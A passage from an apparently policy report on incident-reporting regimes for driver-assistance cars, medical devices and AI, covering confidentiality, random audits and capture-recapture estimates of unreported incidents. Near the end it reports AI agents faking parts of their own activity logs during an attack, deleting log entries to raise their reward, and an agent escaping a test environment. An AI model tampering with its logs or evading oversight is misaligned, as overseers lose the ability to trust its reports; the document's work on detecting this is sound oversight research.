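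The delay may be temporary, but another problem is built into the design, which requires applicants to say in advance which data they need and why. According to Hogan Lovells, companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers reply that overly precise requests could prevent them from finding risks nobody has anticipated. The researchers' point is especially important for incident data, where the aim is often to find a fault that nobody has described yet. The journalists who uncovered the hidden stapler reports would probably not have qualified for access.

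Article 40 may soon matter directly for AI. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference that ChatGPT was recently designated as a search engine under the act.

### Pooled data in PARTS

The carmakers in PARTS give their data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the partnership, so that they don't have to show it to competitors. They tell MITRE which vehicles have which driver-assistance systems, and MITRE matches this information with police crash reports. PARTS also has mileage for some vehicles, while the Order's files have none.

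PARTS publishes its methods and combined results, such as the estimate that automatic braking halves crashes in which the equipped car strikes another vehicle. It does not publish results for named carmakers or release the underlying vehicle records, so outsiders can criticize the method but can't rerun the analysis.

An average can hide one company's failure. If nine of ten equally large carmakers had systems that prevented 56% of striking crashes and the tenth carmaker's system prevented none, the combined figure would still be about 50%. Membership is also voluntary, and the study NTSB cited did not include Tesla.

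| | MAUDE | FDA's hidden summaries | Article 40 | PARTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees individual records | Anyone, with redactions | FDA staff | Approved researchers | MITRE |
| Can outsiders name a company? | Yes | Not until the 2019 release | Depends on the conditions of access | No |
| Can others repeat the analysis? | Yes | Not until the 2019 release | Only with their own approval | No |
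| What outsiders have learned | Errors and clusters of reports, but no rates | The scale of the stapler problem, years late | Nothing by May 2026 | Average effects of safety systems |

### Dividing up an AI incident report

No single arrangement suits a whole report. The invented record of the agent that paid suppliers twice could be split like this:

| Who sees it | Parts of the record |
|---|---|
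| Everyone, immediately | IDs, month, developer, model and software version, tools, autonomy, type of harm, approximate loss, what happened |
| Everyone, after a delay | Suspected cause, if someone could still exploit it |
| Approved users | System prompt, activity log, exact times |
| Regulator only | Customer's name and account details |

Five rules could keep companies from moving everything down the table.

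The law should set a closed list of fields that a company can never withhold from the public, including the software version and a short account of what happened. The Order lets companies claim both as confidential. Device makers also compete with each other, yet MAUDE publishes their narratives with only the protected details removed.

Publishing the AI system's version with each incident would give rivals some help. Replacing version names with random but consistent codes would hide the names, but rivals could still see how incidents differ between versions. Publishing versions still seems worthwhile, because outsiders can't trace a faulty update without them.

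Privacy needs more care in AI incident reports than in reports about cars. A chatbot incident might involve a user's medical history or suicidal thoughts, and Electrek's matches show how easily a time and a town can identify a victim. The public part should therefore give the month and country, and leave out quotations from users. It can also disclose that an agent escaped a test environment but omit the details of the flaw the agent used.

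A company should have to explain what a competitor or attacker could do with each passage it wants to hide. The full explanation may itself contain a secret, so the regulator could publish only the category of reason, much as FDA does with its codes. A company that redacts nothing would have no extra work. A company worried about disclosure could write a frank report and redact one sentence instead of leaving it out.

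At present, a company's information stays secret even if NHTSA misses its deadline for ruling on the confidentiality claim. Under a stricter rule, a trade-secret claim still undecided at the deadline would lapse after a warning that gave the company time to go to court. Claims about personal data or an unfixed security flaw should stay in force until the agency rules, because the agency could not undo a mistaken release. This exception would tempt companies to label ordinary secrets as security risks, so the regulator should publish how often each company makes such claims and how often it loses.

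The work of reviewing redacted narratives looks manageable. If Tesla continued to file 85% of the 3,704 Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects each year and redacted every narrative, the agency would have about 3,150 narratives to review. At half an hour each, that would take roughly 1,600 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job.

**Some secrecy should have an end date.** Protection for a security flaw should end soon after the affected companies have fixed it. Trade secrets could expire after three years unless the company gives fresh reasons, since old software is usually less useful to a rival. Personal information should stay protected. The public waited 20 years for the oldest of the FDA's hidden summaries, which dated from 1999 and which doctors could have used at the time.

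Approved outsiders could study prompts and logs on secure computers run by the regulator or a trusted body like MITRE, without being able to download them. Approval should depend on a person's safeguards and independence, so that journalists and nonprofits could qualify as well as universities. The regulator should approve people once and let them explore the data, instead of judging every question in advance as under Article 40. It could check results for secrets before publication, but companies should not be able to block criticism or stop researchers from naming them. A second team should be able to use the same data to test the first team's results.

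Giving more people access would increase the risk of leaks, so details of unfixed flaws should go only to the regulator and to companies that need to fix them. In the US, this kind of access would probably require a new law, since NHTSA says it can't share confidential crash information even with states.

None of these rules removes the worry that publicity makes companies less candid. FDA partly addresses this with a rule that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. That may help in court, but it won't prevent bad press. Medtronic's experience is somewhat reassuring. It publicly reported 1,000 problems with surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Publicity clearly did not stop it from filing, although the numbers don't measure how candid the reports were.

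The case for confidentiality is stronger for near misses, because a developer can easily conceal them. A mandate could therefore limit public data on near misses to counts by product and version, and let only approved users read the individual accounts.

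## How could anyone check that the reports are true and complete?

Even someone who can read an entire incident report still has to decide whether to believe it. There are three things to check, and each needs its own method:

- To find out whether the incident happened as described, compare the report with data recorded at the time.
- To find out whether the coded fields are right, check a random sample of reports against that evidence.
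- To find out whether incidents are missing, compare the company's reports with a list that somebody else compiled.

Passing one check says little about the others. A company could describe every crash it reports perfectly and still leave out half of them.

### What a car records

Nearly all new US cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. The NTSB used this kind of data in San Antonio, the first of the two fatal Ford crashes described earlier. According to Ford's notes, the driver said "he was definitely paying attention to the road", but the car's data did not support that.

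Police downloaded data from the recorder in the air bag module. In the last five seconds before impact, it showed a speed of 74.7 mph, no braking and no evasive steering. A second module, which tracked the driver's eyes, showed that he looked at the road for a total of one second during that time, in three short glances. But the same module classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. A company that copied this label into a report would have misreported the driver's attention, so an investigator needs the raw data too.

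A third module should have recorded whether the car detected the stationary Honda, but it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but the hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived, and the NTSB never established why the data was missing. Investigators also depended on Ford to decrypt the eye-tracking data with a tool that is not sold commercially.

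NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets a timetable for vehicle recorders to save 20 seconds of data, sampled ten times a second, instead of 5 seconds, sampled twice a second. The new standard applies to a quarter of a large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031. NHTSA estimates the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle.

The longer recording will show more of what the car did, such as rolling through a stop sign. But the rule still doesn't require a recorder to save whether driver assistance was on, and 20 seconds is shorter than the Order's 30-second window. NHTSA also declined to adopt a technical standard for logging whether a human or an automated system was driving, because it was outside that rule's scope. The EU already requires recorders to save the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, according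 to NTSB.

By law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Traffic safety researchers can use them without the owner's consent if they don't disclose the owner's identity or the VIN. The manufacturer may hold its own copy of some data, sent by telematics. In the Order, NHTSA asks companies what data are available after a crash but doesn't instruct them to preserve those data. Other federal rules may cover some of those data.

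### Checking a random sample

Nobody could investigate every report as closely as the NTSB investigated San Antonio, but a random sample is enough to find out whether errors are common. If 5% of a company's reports are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reports are all right is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 reports, this is about 0.05, so an auditor who checks that many has about a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

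| Share of reports that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The required sample hardly grows with the size of the company, though it can be smaller for a small one. If 3 of 60 reports are wrong, for example, a sample of 38 is enough. These numbers assume that the auditor recognizes every error. If the evidence exposes only half of the errors, the auditor needs to sample 119 reports to catch one at a 5% error rate.

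Catching an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If 6 of the 59 reports were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

The auditor should sample each company separately. Tesla files about 85% of Level 2 reports, so a sample of 59 from the whole file would contain about 50 from Tesla and 9 from all other companies. The regulator should also choose which reports to check after the company has filed them. The company would then have to keep the evidence for every report, since it couldn't know which ones the regulator would pick.

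Auditors need to agree on what counts as an error. Some records IIHS (2026) excluded from its study were valid reports under the Order's 30-second rule, whereas an ADS entered as Level 2 is clearly an error.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

An audit of filed reports can't find a crash that nobody reported. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many crashes went unreported from the overlap between two incomplete lists of crashes.

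Suppose a company reports 80 crashes. An independent source lists 50 crashes that the company should have reported, and 40 of them are among the 80. The company therefore caught 40 of the 50, or 80%. If it was equally good at catching the rest, its 80 reports are 80% of the total:

total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two lists contain 90 different crashes, so about 10 are on neither. With counts this small, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 90 to 109.

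The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Real lists often break this assumption because both tend to include the serious crashes. Here is an invented example with the same totals:

| | True number | Company's list | Independent list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | 60 | 54 | 40 | 36 |
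| Minor crashes | 65 | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| All crashes | 125 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The totals still give an estimate of 100, but the true number is 125. Estimating serious and minor crashes separately gives the correct numbers, 60 and 65. This works only if the analyst knows what makes a crash likely to appear on both lists.

The estimate can also be too high. If the second list came from customers whose complaints the company had ignored, the overlap would be too small. An overlap of 25 would give an estimate of 160. Bad record linkage has the same effect. If an analyst missed 5 of the 40 matches because of faulty VINs, the estimate would rise to 114.

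The Order itself makes company reports partly dependent on other sources, because a police inquiry or a news story counts as notice and can cause a company to report a crash. Companies must state the source of their notice, so an analyst who uses police records as the second list could first remove the reports prompted by the police.

Each possible second list of crashes has gaps. Police records cover many serious crashes but often don't show whether driver assistance was on. Insurers hear about damage that never reaches the police. Hospitals know about injuries but may not know which car was involved, and the press mostly covers deaths. For Level 2 systems, the most practical approach would be to randomly sample police-reported crashes involving a carmaker's equipped cars and require the carmaker to check its data for each one.

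NHTSA already reviews police reports, media reports and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. In its May 2026 reply to commenters, it doesn't say how many unreported crashes it finds this way. If it published how many crashes each source contains and how many appear in more than one, outsiders could make their own estimates of how many go unreported.

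### NHTSA's case against more verification

Some commenters had asked for independent verification of the reports. In the same reply, NHTSA called this unnecessary for now and gave three main reasons:

- Verification would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh.
- It would increase the burden on companies.
- NHTSA already investigates some incidents further and doesn't rely entirely on what companies report.

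NHTSA also said that real-time checks by third parties and tamper-proof digital ledgers would be design requirements for vehicles, which fall outside a reporting program.

These are good reasons not to verify reports before companies file them. They are much weaker reasons not to audit reports afterwards, because NHTSA would still receive each report as early as it does now.

The audits would be a modest burden. Of the 3,704 Level 2 reports NHTSA expects each year, about 556 would come from companies other than Tesla. Auditing all of those and 59 of Tesla's would mean 615 audits. If each took two hours, the time NHTSA allows for writing a report, companies would spend 1,230 hours a year on audits, adding about 6% to the time the Order takes now. Audits that require data from inside a damaged car would take longer, and NHTSA would need staff to run the program.

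NHTSA's follow-up is valuable, but it can't replace checking a random sample of reports. Staff investigate the reports that look suspicious, so they learn little about errors in those that look ordinary, such as Cruise's report on the crash in which its vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

Because a first report may rest on allegations, the auditor should ask what the company knew when it filed and whether it made the required updates.

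### Penalties, signatures and whistleblowers

A penalty deters a company only if it expects to be caught. If a company thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, a $1.5 million penalty, the amount Cruise paid, would have an expected cost of $75,000. Random audits would raise that chance without changing the maximum fine.

A signed statement that the report is accurate could make someone at the company responsible for checking it. A company must sign a certificate when it asks NHTSA to keep part of a report confidential, but the Order's instructions don't require one for accuracy. If the company later finds an error, the instructions say only that it "should" contact the agency.

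NHTSA's new recorder rule is stricter. Manufacturers must state each year how many of their vehicles meet the standard, whether they comply, and on what basis. They must also keep the VINs until the end of 2033 so NHTSA can check the numbers. A similar statement under the Order could list the data systems the company searched for crashes and any outages in them. It could also confirm when a company had nothing to report, a requirement NHTSA dropped in 2025.

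A false statement may still go unnoticed unless someone inside the company speaks up. The federal Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act lets the government pay auto industry employees or contractors 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. For AI, California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large frontier developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing deliberate omissions, since they can't report incidents that nobody at the company knows about, such as the two Ford crashes before Ford learned of them.

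### When the developer holds the logs

When an AI agent pays a supplier twice, there is no police report, so the developer's activity log may be the only detailed record. That log can be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs during the Hugging Face attack. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports that Qin and colleagues found agents also deleted entries from their own logs when asked, and sometimes without being asked when it raised their reward.

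Developers can make a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Theodoro points out that this doesn't make the log complete, because an action that nobody logged leaves no gap. Numbering every action as it passes through a single point would reveal lost entries, but not actions that bypassed that point.

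Theodoro therefore tested capture-recapture on agents' actions, using two lists of those actions. One list combined two activity logs, and the other came from the final state of the system the agents had worked on, including anything they had sent out. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the software that delivered the logs. Each run of the main test had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log.

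The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, mostly in timing. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs (89.7%), which does not show that it reliably reaches the study's 90% target. An interval based on the two activity logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs.

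The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that leave no trace in the final state. The interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, but was barely wider than before. In another test, agents carried out 86% of their actions through a tool that could run many operations at once, which the logs recorded as a single call. The interval contained the true value 76% of the time.

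This evidence is promising, but it comes from one test setup, and nobody was trying to hide anything during the main experiment. A regulator using the method would have to examine how a company's logs work, because the estimate alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. The second list should also come from a different kind of source. In the earlier example of the double payments, the payment service's log would be much more useful than a second log from the developer.

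These checks depend on the logs still existing. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit. If a regulator drew its sample each January, a company could already have deleted the logs for incidents in the first half of the previous year. Companies could keep the full logs of reported incidents for several years and a random sample of other activity for at least 18 months. Keeping only a sample of the other activity would limit storage costs and the amount of private user data companies hold.

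### Where could a second list of AI incidents come from?

Public databases are the obvious first check on the reports, but most depend on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Kumar and colleagues give a similar warning about their registry of agent incidents, where the counts "track who publishes" and the largest group of records comes from a single research site.

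Comparing two of these databases wouldn't solve the problem. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC, another public collection, had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). They used different fields, and AIAAIC also accepted controversies. To the extent that both rely on the same news coverage, their overlap is little evidence about incidents that no journalist covered.

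Matching records of the same incident would be difficult too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's incident monitor groups news articles within a four-day window. Later articles about the same incident can therefore create duplicate entries, which would distort a capture-recapture estimate.

Businesses that use AI are a better source, because they have their own records and often notice the harm first. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires businesses that use high-risk systems to report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. Telling the provider first helps it respond quickly, but also makes the two sets of reports dependent, since the provider may learn of an incident only from its customer. Recording how each company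 first heard of an incident would let analysts correct for this, as with the Order.

Users can report harm that neither company has noticed, and California's portal already accepts reports from the public. But users usually can't see which model version was running or why it failed, so a regulator would need to pass their reports to the developer and require an answer.

Flaw reports from security researchers provide a different kind of check because they can show when a developer learned of a weakness. If the developer later calls the same weakness unforeseen in an incident report, an auditor has good reason to question that claim. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, flaws reported this way had rarely caused harm, so these reports are a poor basis for counting harmful incidents.

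Outside auditors can examine evidence that none of these groups can see. METR's investigation with Redwood Research uncovered the faked logs at OpenAI, but the company limited what the investigators could examine. Under a reporting mandate, the regulator or the auditor should choose the period and draw the sample. The calculation behind the 59 reports holds only if the sample is random, and a company that controls what the auditor sees could leave out its worst incidents.
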